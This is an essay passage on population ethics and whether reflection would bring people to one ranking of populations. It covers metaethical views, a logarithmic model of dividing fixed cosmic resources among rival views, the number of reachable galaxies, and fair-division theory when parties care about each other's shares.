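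People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that the church should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If fear of punishment or loss of trade explains some of today's agreement, that part may not last once those pressures disappear.

People have done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may not stay close. Two people who leave the same spot are still near each other after ten metres, whatever directions they chose, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture reflection as an at least partly random walk through possible views. Future people may also be able to alter their own minds, and may rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities, which would give them more ways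 to diverge.

How much this analogy shows depends on whether anything pulls the walkers together. If two people each take 10,000 steps of equal length in random directions, they typically end up about 141 step lengths apart, and the typical distance keeps growing as they walk. If they also move 1 per cent of the way back towards a common point before each step, the typical distance levels off at about 10 step lengths. Good arguments might pull people together in this way. When Caviola and colleagues told participants to reflect on happy populations, answers moved on average towards the total view, which is very slight evidence of a common direction. But a shift in the average doesn't show that individuals' answers moved closer together, and the participants had only minutes to reflect.

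Even if reflection did lead people to one view, many might not want to follow it. Suppose a man is buying his partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, he would see no justification for favouring his partner over strangers. He will probably buy the present anyway. Others might permit only reflection that could not change their religion or their concern for biological humans, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. Wealth also does not reliably make people act on impartial values. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

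The main argument then splits into two cases, moral realism and anti-realism. If realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, but the correct view will probably strike most of them as strange or even alien. Internalists hold that anyone who believes an act is wrong necessarily has some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people may avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their own interests. Externalists hold that someone can believe a moral truth without being motivated by it at all, so people might agree about what is best and then not act on it.

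If anti-realism is true, there is no independent moral fact for people to converge on. MacAskill and Moorhouse concentrate on subjectivism. In its simplest form, one outcome is better than another for a person if that person prefers it, and people's preferences differ. A more sophisticated subjectivist appeals to what people would prefer after some idealising process, but then has to say which process counts. It would be odd to reject objective moral facts and then insist that one process is objectively correct. If each person instead uses the process she prefers, two sets of questions remain open.

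To arrive at the same ranking, people would have to agree both on values and on how to reflect on them. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, aiming to maximise total happiness, could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or other physical structure produce them most efficiently. People who did not share that theory would also have to agree on what welfare is, whether anything else matters, and the exact rate at which some goods lose value as they accumulate. In reflecting, people also have to decide how much weight to give simplicity relative to intuition, how to resolve conflicts among their own wishes, and how far from their present values they are willing to go. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with different starting points would settle all of this in the same way. They think shared human preferences are very unlikely to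 lead two people to the same choice from an astronomical number of options.

Many people expect humans to converge with one another while aliens and AI systems end up elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this less plausible than either convergence among many kinds of mind or no convergence even among humans. If something about the world draws minds towards one view, it should draw many kinds of mind, and if nothing does, being human is not enough to produce agreement. They recommend acting more on the assumption of broad convergence, mainly because the best actions achieve more if it is true, but this is not evidence that people will converge.

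The haystack comparison is more persuasive about the best experience than about the critical level. The range of possible experiences is vast, and nothing in ordinary human life prepares people to agree on the best one. The critical level is a single number, and to choose between Few and Many, the settlers only need to agree on whether it is above or below about 1.01. Shared psychology might produce that much agreement even if it could never produce identical rankings. The surveys give little sign of this, though, and if small differences in values ruin most of a future's value, as MacAskill and Moorhouse believe, approximate agreement would often be inadequate.

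The half of the argument about realism also supports the plurality claim less than it may seem to. If people know the correct ranking but aren't motivated to follow it, there is still only one correct ranking. Their lack of motivation matters more for the division claim, because they would still want different things done with the galaxy.

### Whether a person has one idealised self

Agreement between people requires each of them to have reasonably definite idealised values. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) examines the view that something is valuable relative to a person because she would value it after idealisation. Carlsmith finds this view attractive partly because it allows for people to be wrong about their own values. In one of his examples, Cindy accepts the average view but would switch to the total view if she learned more about the average view's counterintuitive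 implications.

The first problem is how to choose an idealising process, since nobody can test whether it gives the right values. If a robot had the goal of making paperclips written into a particular part of its memory, its designers could give it more knowledge and check that it still had the same goal. Human beliefs, desires and habits of thought are a jumble. Idealisation is supposed to turn them into a definite set of values, so there is no definite set beforehand to compare with the result.

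Giving a person full information may not settle what she should value. Carlsmith imagines that a fully informed version of himself would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This being might urge him to create patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines instead of a world of happy puppies, and be unable to explain why in terms he could understand. It is unclear whether he should defer to it or regard it as an alien. The order in which someone learns things may also affect what she ends up valuing. And if facts alone can't determine what people should value, as many anti-realists believe, even a complete set of facts can't.

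Population ethics provides an example. Suppose a settler ranks fixed populations by total welfare and accepts independence, but rejects both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. If she also thinks that every population has an exact neutral level for new lives, her commitments are inconsistent. With full information, she would see the inconsistency but not which commitment to give up. She may become attached to independence and accept the Repugnant Conclusion if she spends years thinking about unaffected people in distant galaxies, or give up independence if she spends those years imagining lives barely worth living.

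Carlsmith also considers letting each person's present preferences select the process. But preferences about how to reflect can conflict as much as other preferences do, and it isn't obvious why they should have more authority. Someone who likes a method of reflection might reasonably abandon it on learning that it would destroy something she cherishes. The remaining option is to use the process she would choose if she were idealised, but this is circular, and it excludes too little, since someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips would probably endorse the brainwashing.

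More reflection doesn't clearly help. If ten copies of Carlsmith thinking for a thousand years could make a mistake, he could ask for a hundred copies or a billion years, and there seems to be no natural place to stop. He accepts that different processes might agree, or mostly agree, and few of his possible selves would want to fill the universe with helium. But he concludes that people can't always try to approximate the person they would become under ideal conditions, and that sometimes they have to create themselves. On this account, a settler who chooses a critical level may be partly deciding what to care about, and another settler could decide differently without making a mistake.

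The origin of morality is another reason to doubt that each person has one canonical idealised self. Evolution gave people intuitions that helped them cooperate in small groups, not a complete method for making decisions, and the pressures that shaped those intuitions sometimes conflicted. People think that killing children is terrible and that not having children is fine, but many also think that human extinction would be terrible even if it happened because nobody had children. Many moral concepts also have blurred edges. People who can recognise a table still can't say exactly where tables end and desks or benches begin, and the boundaries of boredom or contentment may be no sharper.

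An idealised self might find a precise theory, or it might decide that ethics doesn't need one. It could leave some comparisons undecided, or use one set of principles when few lives are at stake and another when many are. Even a single person's reflection could therefore end with several rankings, or with one that has gaps, though not every answer would be acceptable.

### Interests and the creation of people

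Another approach holds that ethics is about individuals' interests and goals, which explains why fixed populations might be easier to deal with than variable ones. When everyone affected already exists, their goals provide a lot of guidance. A decent person respects those goals, and someone who wants to do the most altruistic thing tries to help people achieve them. But when a choice determines who will exist, it also determines how many interests there will be and what kind, so concern for interests no longer gives a complete answer.

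The approach draws on the philosopher Johann Frick, who criticises the assumption that well-being is something to promote, with more always being better. On that assumption, making an existing person happier and creating a new happy person achieve much the same thing. Frick replies that well-being matters because people matter, not the reverse. He compares having a child to making a promise. It is good to keep a promise, but nobody has to make more promises in order to keep them. Similarly, the well-being of a person someone creates matters, but this gives no reason to create people to increase well-being.

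The philosopher David Heyd provides the second main idea. In Genesis, God looks at the world and finds it "very good", and Heyd asks whether this means good for God, good for the humans in it, or just good. If value always depends on someone for whom things can go well or badly, there is no standpoint from which creating people is simply good. The approach therefore allows only two standpoints, that of people who exist or certainly will exist, and that of people who might be created. It doesn't adopt Frick's whole theory, which supports the asymmetry, and it lets people hold the total view as a personal ideal.

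Possible people can't speak, so a would-be creator has to imagine a hearing at which they make complaints and appeals. Any decent creator must take a complaint seriously, even if she has no special wish to benefit anybody. People could complain if she gave them lives they regretted, or poor circumstances when she could easily have given them better ones. They could also complain of constant misery, even if she had made them want to exist. An appeal is addressed to a creator who already wants to help. One possible person might ask for the best chance of a happy life, even at some risk of a bad one. Another might not mind never existing, and ask her above all to avoid the risk of a bad life.

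No creator can satisfy all such appeals, and no neutral standpoint remains from which to weigh them, so the approach accepts several answers as defensible. A person may devote her altruism to those who exist anyway and merely avoid giving new people grounds for complaint. She may instead want as many happy people as possible to exist, or give priority to preventing bad lives. Similarly, a sprinter and a marathon runner can both be athletically fit in different ways.

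This rules out the settlers creating miserable people but otherwise leaves much to their own ideals. The inhabitants of Many might also have grounds for complaint if the settlers could easily have made those same people's lives much better, though not if the lives are modest only because resources are limited. The approach also treats existing people very differently from possible ones, since it allows settlers to leave a galaxy empty but not to empty an inhabited one to prevent some minor suffering.

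One serious objection to relying on imagined testimony from possible people is that it depends on which people one imagines. Another is that a creator could design beings who would approve of whatever she planned. A third, acknowledged but still unsolved, arises when a creator chooses between making one person with a mediocre life and a different person with an excellent life. If she creates the first person, nobody seems to have a complaint, since that person would otherwise not exist, but the choice still looks wrong. Treating new people as a group whose interests deserve care may help, though the details are unclear.

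Fixed populations are also not quite as simple as the approach suggests. A critic can reject objective value and still think that pleasure is good for people whether or not they want it. If that's right, promoting people's goals isn't always the best way to help them. A realist about value will reject the claim that no neutral standpoint exists. The approach describes well what population ethics might look like without objective value, but someone who believes in objective value would need a separate argument to abandon that belief.

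### Inconsistent principles and moral facts

Some philosophers find such an argument in the impossibility theorems. Jeff McMahan regards problems in population ethics as "the greatest challenge to realism in ethics". Shelly Kagan has suggested that the inconsistencies would be easier to accept without realism, because if morality is only a tool, the best tool might be inconsistent. Arrhenius raises a different worry, that if even our most carefully considered moral intuitions conflict, we may have reason to distrust all of them. Moberger (2024) rejects these arguments in *Impossible Ethics*.

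He begins by imagining a discovery that 1 + 1 = 2 contradicts 2 + 2 = 4. This would destroy confidence in arithmetic, because both claims seem conclusively true and nobody would know which to reject. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, by contrast, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, although these beliefs can't all be true. This inconsistency does no harm, because everyone knew beforehand that each belief might be wrong, and the beliefs remain extremely reliable.

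Moberger thinks the principles in population ethics are more like the beliefs about lottery tickets. They are general claims about all possible populations, so one could be false in some strange case and still be nearly true, as Newton's mechanics was. Nobody had reason to doubt that apples fall when the error in Newton's theory was discovered. Some of the principles are also less certain than others. One of Arrhenius's theorems includes the condition that, whatever population exists, adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number of lives barely worth living. Supporters of the total view deny this, and they are not obviously confused. The theorem's other conditions may together be a good argument against this one.

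Moberger adds that arguments of this kind would prove too much. Free will seems incompatible with both determinism and indeterminism, moral responsibility seems to require free will, and people seem to be morally responsible. These claims are inconsistent too, but few philosophers conclude that all their intuitions about freedom and responsibility are worthless.

Moberger also answers two arguments for anti-realism. Christopher Cowie argues that the conflicting principles are built into the concept of goodness, so nothing can be good, just as nothing can be a round square. This would support error theory, the view that moral judgements are systematically false. Moberger replies that someone who understands the word "good" can accept the total or the average view without seeming almost crazy, so at least some of the principles can't be part of the word's meaning. Arrhenius suggests that the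 theorems might give some support to non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes and not beliefs, because conflicting attitudes about remote cases need not worry us much. Moberger replies that the convenience of worrying less is not evidence that non-cognitivism is true.

Moberger's case against general scepticism is convincing. The theorems are no reason to doubt that torture is wrong. But the judgements he defends most firmly compare particular, familiar populations, such as Sweden today and Sweden during the Black Death. The settlers need a judgement about populations unlike any that have existed, and he accepts that some scepticism is appropriate about most philosophical questions. His comparison with free will also gives little hope of agreement, since philosophers have argued about free will for centuries. Showing that the theorems don't refute realism leaves open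 whether realism is true and, if it is, which ranking is correct.

### Which metaethical views allow many rankings

Only some metaethical views make it likely that several rankings would survive reflection. Moral realism alone doesn't guarantee a complete ranking, because the moral facts might leave some populations incomparable.

| Metaethical view | What would make a ranking correct | Would there be more than one? |
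|---|---|---|
| Realism, with a complete ranking | Facts independent of anyone's attitudes | No, even if people never agree on it |
| Realism, with gaps | The same kind of facts, but they leave some pairs of populations unranked | No, but the one correct ranking might not choose between Few and Many |
| Simple subjectivism | A person's present preferences | Yes, since preferences differ |
| Idealising subjectivism, with one process for everybody | What a person would prefer after that process | Only if the process leads people to different places |
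| Idealising subjectivism, with each person's own process | What a person would prefer after reflecting as she wishes to | Very probably, and perhaps even for one person |
| Ethics as concern for interests, without objective value | Interests, as far as they settle the matter, and then personal ideals | Yes, where a choice determines who exists |
| Non-cognitivism | Nothing independent of people's attitudes | Yes, unless their attitudes happen to agree |
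| Error theory | Nothing | No ranking would be correct, though people could still prefer different ones |

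## What each ranking would do with the same resources

Even if several rankings survive reflection, their supporters might be content with the same plan, as supporters of the average and total views nearly are on climate policy. Whether the settlers could agree on a plan in this way depends partly on what each of them would do with limited matter and energy. The choice among Few, Many and Empty left this out because it took the three plans as given, without considering the matter and energy each would require.

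### A model with fixed resources

As an illustration, suppose the settlers divide R units of resources equally among n people, so each person gets r = R/n. Each person's welfare is ln r, the natural logarithm of r, so doubling someone's resources adds about 0.69 to their welfare however much they had before. Someone with one unit has a welfare of 0.

On the total view, the value of a plan is n ln r, or R(ln r)/r. R is fixed, so the best plan has the largest (ln r)/r. The slope of (ln r)/r is (1 − ln r)/r², which is positive when ln r is below 1 and negative when ln r is above 1. The best plan therefore gives each person e units, about 2.72, and a welfare of 1.

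This is because a newcomer adds her own welfare, ln r, but takes r units from everyone else. Each unit is worth about 1/r to whoever loses it, so the others lose about 1 in total welfare. Adding people therefore raises the total as long as each newcomer's welfare would be above 1. So with fixed resources, the total view doesn't favor lives barely worth living. If the settlers divided a million units among 990,000 people, total welfare would be just under 10,000, compared with about 368,000 under the best plan.

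On a critical-level view, each additional person adds ln r − c to a plan's value and lowers the others' total welfare by about 1. The plan's value is R(ln r − c)/r, and its slope is R(1 + c − ln r)/r², so the value peaks at r = e^(1+c). Everyone then has a welfare of 1 + c, and the best population is smaller than on the total view by a factor of e^c, which is about 20 when c is 3.

On the average view, the value of a plan is ln(R/n), which is highest when n is as small as possible. If nobody exists yet, one person should get everything. If some people already exist, the best plan is to create no one else. On a person-affecting view, the best plan is also to spend everything on the people who already exist, although its supporters wouldn't object to adding less happy people who took nothing from anyone.

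Suppose R is a million units and 1,000 settlers already exist. The table shows each plan's score on each view, as a percentage of the highest score possible on that view with a million units. The last column applies to both the average view (counting only people in this galaxy) and the person-affecting view.

| Plan | People | Welfare of each | Total view | Critical level of 1 | Critical level of 3 | Average or person-affecting view |
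|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the total view | 368,000 | 1 | 100% | 0% | −4,017% | 14% |
| Best with c = 1 | 135,000 | 2 | 74% | 100% | −739% | 29% |
| Best with c = 3 | 18,000 | 4 | 20% | 41% | 100% | 58% |
| Create nobody | 1,000 | 6.9 | 2% | 4% | 21% | 100% |

When c is 1, the critical-level plan achieves 74 per cent of the maximum possible value on the total view. The total view's plan has no value on the critical-level view, because everyone in it has a welfare of exactly 1, the critical level. When c is 3, the critical-level plan achieves only 20 per cent of the maximum on the total view, but the total view's plan scores about −40 times the maximum on the critical-level view.

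The same asymmetry appears between any two critical levels. If a view has a critical level of c and the settlers carry out the plan that would be best at c + d, the plan scores (1 + d)e^(−d) of that view's maximum. When d is positive, the score falls towards zero as d grows but never reaches it, because everyone in the plan has a life above the view's critical level and the only loss is that there are fewer people than the view would choose. When d is below −1, the score is negative and has no lower limit. For example, the total view's plan gives everyone a welfare of 1 and has 20 times as many people as the plan that is best at a critical level of 3. A settler with that critical level counts each of those lives as a loss of 2, so she would much prefer an empty galaxy.

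These percentages don't show that supporters of the total view should give way, because each compares a plan with the maximum on one view, and the model has no way to weigh a percentage point on one view against a percentage point on another. More resources wouldn't help, since R cancels out when each side scores the other's best plan. A smaller difference in critical levels would help a great deal. If the levels differed by 0.1, each side's plan would score more than 99 per cent on the other's view, so the two sides would have little to bargain over.

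The disagreement between the total and critical-level views also depends on diminishing returns. If welfare were r − 1 instead of ln r, the value of a plan would be R − n on the total view and R − (1 + c)n on a critical-level view, so the best plan on either view would have as few people as possible. Diminishing returns are a safe assumption for human beings, who can consume only so much, but perhaps not for beings designed to keep benefiting from more resources.

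In *No easy eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill reach similar conclusions without a formula. They note that, with fixed resources, the best future on the total view might contain vast numbers of beings with comparatively low welfare, and the opposite could be true on critical-level views. They add that if each extra year adds less to a life than the one before, a few extraordinarily long lives would waste most of the available value on the total view, whereas a future of happy but very short lives might be worse than nothing on a critical-level view.

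### Satiable and linear values

On the total and critical-level views, the value of the best plan is proportional to R, so doubling the resources always doubles the value. Such values are linear, while satiable values are almost fully met by a limited amount of resources. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, point out that economists' usual assumption that more is better must fail at some quantity. For example, more blueberries are better than fewer, but not once there are absurdly many.

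The person-affecting view in the model falls between the two. The welfare of each of the 1,000 settlers grows logarithmically with resources, so it has no upper limit, but each doubling of R adds only 0.69 to it. If there is instead a limit to how well a human life can go, a view on which only existing people matter is satiable.

Suppose 20 billion galaxies are available. On a satiable view, one galaxy is enough to reach 99 per cent of the maximum value, while on a linear view each galaxy adds the same amount. If supporters of the satiable view take one galaxy and leave the rest to supporters of the linear view, the first group gets nearly everything it wanted and the second loses one part in 20 billion. The two groups hardly conflict, provided neither objects to what the other does with its galaxies.

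Two linear views with different targets, such as pleasure and satisfied preferences, conflict over every galaxy, because a galaxy that goes to one side is lost to the other. A side with 30 per cent of the galaxies gets about 30 per cent of its maximum, or less if it considers the other side's use of the rest harmful. For example, if the total view and a view with a critical level of 3 each got half the galaxies, the critical-level side would rank the result far below an empty universe.

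### How much is within reach

People could only ever reach a limited number of galaxies, because the expansion of space is accelerating. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that even light sent today could never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away. He calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe. It contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies astronomers can currently observe. Most of the others are visible because their light set out long ago.

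Other sources roughly agree. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the limit at a redshift of about 1.8, as Ord does. Redshift measures how much the expansion of space has stretched a galaxy's light, and is higher for more distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the same figure as Tarsney and Thomas, 20 billion reachable galaxies. *A Map of the Universe*, by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott and colleagues, estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, or about 100 billion for each of those 20 billion galaxies.

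Ships would reach fewer galaxies than light would. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate that probes could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at 50 per cent of the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent, and 4.13 billion at 99 per cent. These figures cover only bright galaxies, which partly explains why even the highest is well below 20 billion. Energy would be only a minor obstacle, because about six hours of the Sun's output could launch the whole fleet, even in their most demanding case, if each probe carried a 30-gram machine that could copy itself on arrival. This assumes technology that nobody has built, including a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

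These limits depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord says this isn't settled, and that the limits might not hold if the expansion didn't accelerate. Other civilisations could also take much of the space first. According to *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, a model of expanding alien civilisations by Robin Hanson and colleagues suggests that humanity would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

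The settlers have little reason to hurry. Ord estimates that about three galaxies a year become unreachable, so reflecting for another million years would lose roughly three million, or 0.015 per cent of the 20 billion within reach. A supporter of a linear view would consider this a real loss, but a small one compared with filling all the galaxies with the wrong population. A supporter of a satiable view would barely notice it, since the Milky Way alone has about 250 billion stars, or 25 for each of ten billion people.

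Even on linear views, value can't grow without limit. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that if the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 100,000 years, it would become about 10⁸⁶⁰ times as large. Over that time the speed of light would confine humanity to the Milky Way, and they argue that no plausible use of one galaxy could produce so much value. Supporters of linear views therefore have to compete for finite resources.

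### Whether satiable values are plausible

The amount of conflict would depend on how many people hold satiable values and whether those values withstand scrutiny. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many do. They call a view easygoing if a wide range of futures would achieve most of the value of the best feasible one, and fussy if only a narrow range would. They measure value using gambles, so a future is half as good as the best feasible one if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

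Linear views are hard to satisfy, because they imply that an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think a few uses of resources are probably far more valuable than nearly all the others. As part of their evidence, they cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about experiences that no human brain could have.

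Small disagreements appear to cause little loss of value in the logarithmic model, but they can cause a large loss in another simple model from Moorhouse and MacAskill. In that model, the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each of which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth only about 0.03, although the average factor is 0.5, and a single factor near zero makes the whole future nearly worthless. The logarithmic model fits two settlers who differ only over the exact critical level, but the product model is a better guide if one of them thinks that a population of happy clones is nearly worthless and the other doesn't mind clones at all.

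Bounded views, on which value has an upper limit, seem more likely to be satiable. They also avoid an unattractive feature of linear views. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future in which a hundred billion happy and free people live in our solar system at any one time. On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a nearly ideal use of all the galaxies, and extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of this future.

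But most bounded views are fussy too. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that levels off is almost straight, so the view behaves like a linear one. Values are satiable only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to approach.

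How the view combines good and bad things then matters. Suppose it totals the good and the bad separately, applies a limit to each total, and then combines the results. If one happy solar system gets more than halfway to the upper limit, one equally miserable solar system would get more than halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation that filled 2 × 10²¹ star systems with happy people and a single system with miserable people would therefore lose more than half of the achievable value. If the view has no limit on bad things, the loss can be even larger.

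The alternative is to subtract bad things from good ones first and then apply the limit. This does produce an easygoing view, but it has a strange implication. A future with a million galaxies of misery balanced by a million galaxies of happiness would be no better than extinction, but adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably mistaken.

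Their argument is about which views are plausible as complete accounts of value. But anyone dividing the universe has to deal with the views people actually hold, and many people seem to hold satiable ones. In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants typically wanted a happy civilisation of modest size, perhaps partly for fear of overcrowding, but objected more strongly to an unhappy one as its population grew. This suggests that their values are satiable for happiness but less so for misery. Someone with such values could need almost none of the galaxies for her own purposes and still care about what happened in all of them.

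### Near resources for some, distant ones for others

*Stratified Utopia* proposes using nearer resources to satisfy ordinary values and distant galaxies to satisfy unusual, large-scale ones. Ordinary values, such as wanting to raise children or enjoy a party at the weekend, are satiable. They mostly concern the next million years or so on and near Earth, and a modest amount of resources would meet them. Large-scale values, such as maximising total welfare, are linear and give equal weight to every time and place. MacAskill has suggested a simpler version, in which one group turns the Milky Way into a pleasant and free society and a group of utilitarians gets everything else.

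The essay describes imaginary concentric shells around the Earth. The innermost is today's world without extreme poverty or factory farming. In the next shells, people live for centuries. Further out they have mechanical bodies, and beyond that they live in simulations. The outermost shells contain minds designed for maximum welfare, or arrangements of matter whose point nobody alive today could understand.

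Suppose two sides prefer different kinds of resources, and each values its preferred kind a hundred times as much as the other. If each side gets all of its preferred kind, it has 100 of a possible 101 points, or 99 per cent. If they split both kinds evenly, each has 50.5 points. The first arrangement is the solution under two standard bargaining formulas.

The essay puts the chance of such an outcome at about 5 per cent, the product of four rough estimates: a 75 per cent chance that resources will go to whoever values them most, 50 per cent that ordinary and large-scale values will have comparable influence, 45 per cent that they will still want different resources when the division takes place, and 30 per cent that the arrangement will last. These numbers are guesses, as the essay more or less acknowledges, but the proposal looks most vulnerable on the last condition, which has the lowest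 estimate.

Ordinary values might not stay satiable. If somebody told an AI system to make as much money as possible, it would have a use for distant galaxies even if its owner had none. People who want to be richer than their neighbours might compete for stars, which would use up resources without changing who was ahead, so they would all gain by agreeing not to. Someone who now cares only about her own town might, after long reflection, come to care about strangers everywhere.

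The expansion of space would eventually protect the arrangement from invasion, but it also makes agreements hard to check. Ord expects that in about 150 billion years it will cut each cluster or group of galaxies off from all the others, after which none could invade another. But a ship that left today for a galaxy more than about 8 billion light years away could never send a message back after it arrived, so people on Earth would never find out whether the settlers there had kept their word.

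A reader raised the more basic objection that some people's utopias are horrors to others. One person may think the natural world is full of suffering, while another thinks life in an environment managed entirely by AI would be torture for everyone in it. If each considers the other's ideal worse than nothing, neither will be satisfied with a share of the universe as long as the other also has one.

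The essay's author replied that such conflicts are possible but seem rare over the nearer resources. People who think nature is full of suffering usually care about suffering everywhere, so they would care far more about the distant galaxies than about Earth. The author considered disputes over sacred places more common. For example, some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, while others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

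This reply may protect the Earth, but it moves the conflict to the distant galaxies, where nearly all the resources are. Someone focused on suffering and someone who holds the total view would both want those galaxies, and the first might think the second's use of them terrible. People with satiable values could object too. An environmentalist might need only one planet but want everyone to leave the other galaxies untouched. The essay suggests keeping information about the outer shells from people in the inner ones, partly so that ordinary life doesn't seem trivial. That might spare the environmentalist some distress, but if she thinks transforming a galaxy is bad, not knowing about it doesn't make it less bad by her values.

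*Stratified Utopia* also treats the large-scale values mostly as a single party. The beings with maximum welfare in its outer shells might be vast numbers of small minds in constant euphoria or a single enormous one, depending on what "our mature population ethics" favours. Someone who holds the total view and someone with a critical level of 3 could agree to leave the Earth alone, but they would still have to decide how many people should live in the other 20 billion galaxies.

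## Dividing the universe into shares

Settlers who can't agree on one plan for those galaxies could divide them, and each side could populate its share as it liked. The theory of fair division covers such problems, and its standard example is a cake. The cake stands for anything that people can cut anywhere and whose parts they may value differently, such as land or time on a shared computer. The mathematician Hugo Steinhaus formulated the problem while in hiding during the Second World War, according to Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang's *Externalities in Cake Cutting*.

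### Fair shares of a cake

A division among k claimants is proportional if each of them values her own piece at 1/k or more of the cake. It is envy-free if no claimant would rather have somebody else's piece. With more than two claimants, envy-freeness is the stricter standard. Suppose one of three claimants values her own piece at 35 per cent of the cake and the other two at 50 and 15 per cent. She has at least a third, but she envies whoever got the piece she values at 50 per cent. If she envied nobody, she would value no piece above her own, so hers would be worth at least a third to her.

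Two people can reach an envy-free division if one cuts the cake into two pieces she values equally and the other chooses. For k people, Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier described a procedure in 1961 in which a knife moves slowly across the cake. The first person who thinks the part behind the knife is worth 1/k of the whole calls out, takes that part and leaves. The others value what remains at (k − 1)/k or more, since otherwise they would have called out sooner. They repeat the procedure, and everyone ends up with at least 1/k by her own measure. Walter Stromquist showed in 1980 that an envy-free division into k connected pieces, which takes only k − 1 cuts, also exists.

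These results are attractive for people with rival rankings because they don't require comparing one claimant's satisfaction with another's. If the galaxies are all alike and every view is linear, the settlers can simply take equal numbers of galaxies, which is both proportional and envy-free.

But the theorems assume that each claimant cares only about her own piece. That is reasonable for cake but usually false for someone who ranks whole populations, because those populations include the people in the other side's galaxies.

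### Caring about the other side's share

A spillover is the value, positive or negative, that one party places on what happens in another party's share. The logarithmic model of welfare shows how large spillovers can be. Suppose supporters of the total view and of a critical-level view each get half the resources and carry out the plan they consider best. The table gives each side's score as a percentage of the highest score it could get if it controlled all the resources.

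| Side | Critical level of the critical-level side | From its own half | From the other half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1 | 50% | 37% | 87% |
| Critical-level view | 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Total view | 3 | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Critical-level view | 3 | 50% | −2,009% | −1,959% |

When the critical level, c, is 1, the division is proportional. The critical-level side is indifferent to the total side's half, and the total side gains from the good lives in the critical-level half. When c is 3, the total side's crowded half lowers the critical-level side's overall score to about −20 times its maximum. An empty universe scores zero, so the critical-level side prefers it to an equal division. It has this preference whenever c exceeds about 1.28.

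Unequal shares don't solve the problem. With c at 3, the critical-level side would need about 97.6 per cent of the resources for the result to be as good as an empty universe, and 98.8 per cent to reach half its maximum. The total side needs about 38 per cent to reach half its maximum, so no division gives both sides half their maximum if each uses its share as it likes.

Some views fit the usual assumption better. If the existing settlers all live in one share, people who hold a person-affecting view on which only those settlers' welfare matters will be indifferent to what happens elsewhere. If they also accept the asymmetry, they will object to miserable lives anywhere but not mind how many happy people the other side creates.

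The average view has the opposite problem, because every person anywhere affects its score. With 1,000 existing settlers and all of a million units of resources, its supporters' plan would give an average welfare of 6.9. If they had only half the resources, the settlers would still have a welfare of 6.2 each, but the total side would use the other half to create about 184,000 people at welfare 1. The overall average would then be about 1.03, compared with 1 if the total side had everything. So half the resources is worth almost nothing to the average side, which would need about 99.6 per cent to reach half its maximum. These figures count only people in the model. With enough unaffected lives elsewhere, as Tarsney and Thomas showed, the average view would behave like a critical-level view, and its spillovers would depend on how well those other lives went.

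Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering. In the simplest version, only suffering counts, so the best possible score is zero. Any fraction of zero is also zero, so a proportional division could not contain suffering in anybody's share. One supporter of this view could then veto every plan in which even one person suffered.

Spillovers can also make a division pointless for everyone. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a donor, Jane, who is torn equally between the total view and anti-natalism, the view that it is seriously wrong to create people, even happy ones. Under the total view, she should fund a fertility charity whose work would lead to two more births. Under anti-natalism, she should fund a contraception charity that would prevent two. If she splits her money evenly, the charities' effects cancel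 out, and by the standards of both theories she might as well have done nothing. Galaxies are different because leaving one empty doesn't depopulate another. But a side that wants people and a side that wants none could each still think the other's half cancels out its own.

### Which guarantees survive

Brânzei and colleagues extended the theory of cake cutting to claimants who care about one another's pieces. In their model, each of n claimants assigns n values to every part of the cake, one for each claimant who might receive it. Her score for a division is the total value she assigns to the pieces, given who receives each one. A division is proportional if each claimant's score is at least 1/n of her score for the division she likes best. It is swap envy-free if no claimant could raise her score by exchanging her piece for another's, and swap stable if no exchange between any two claimants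 would raise anyone's score, including the score of a claimant outside the exchange.

The last condition matters if people care about who gets what. Suppose Ann's, Ben's and Cat's parties have one galaxy each. Ann's party wants to keep its own galaxy but wants the other two parties to swap theirs, perhaps because Ben's party would preserve a nebula that Cat's party is about to dismantle. If Ann's party has a third of its maximum, the division is proportional and swap envy-free for Ann's party, but it is not swap stable.

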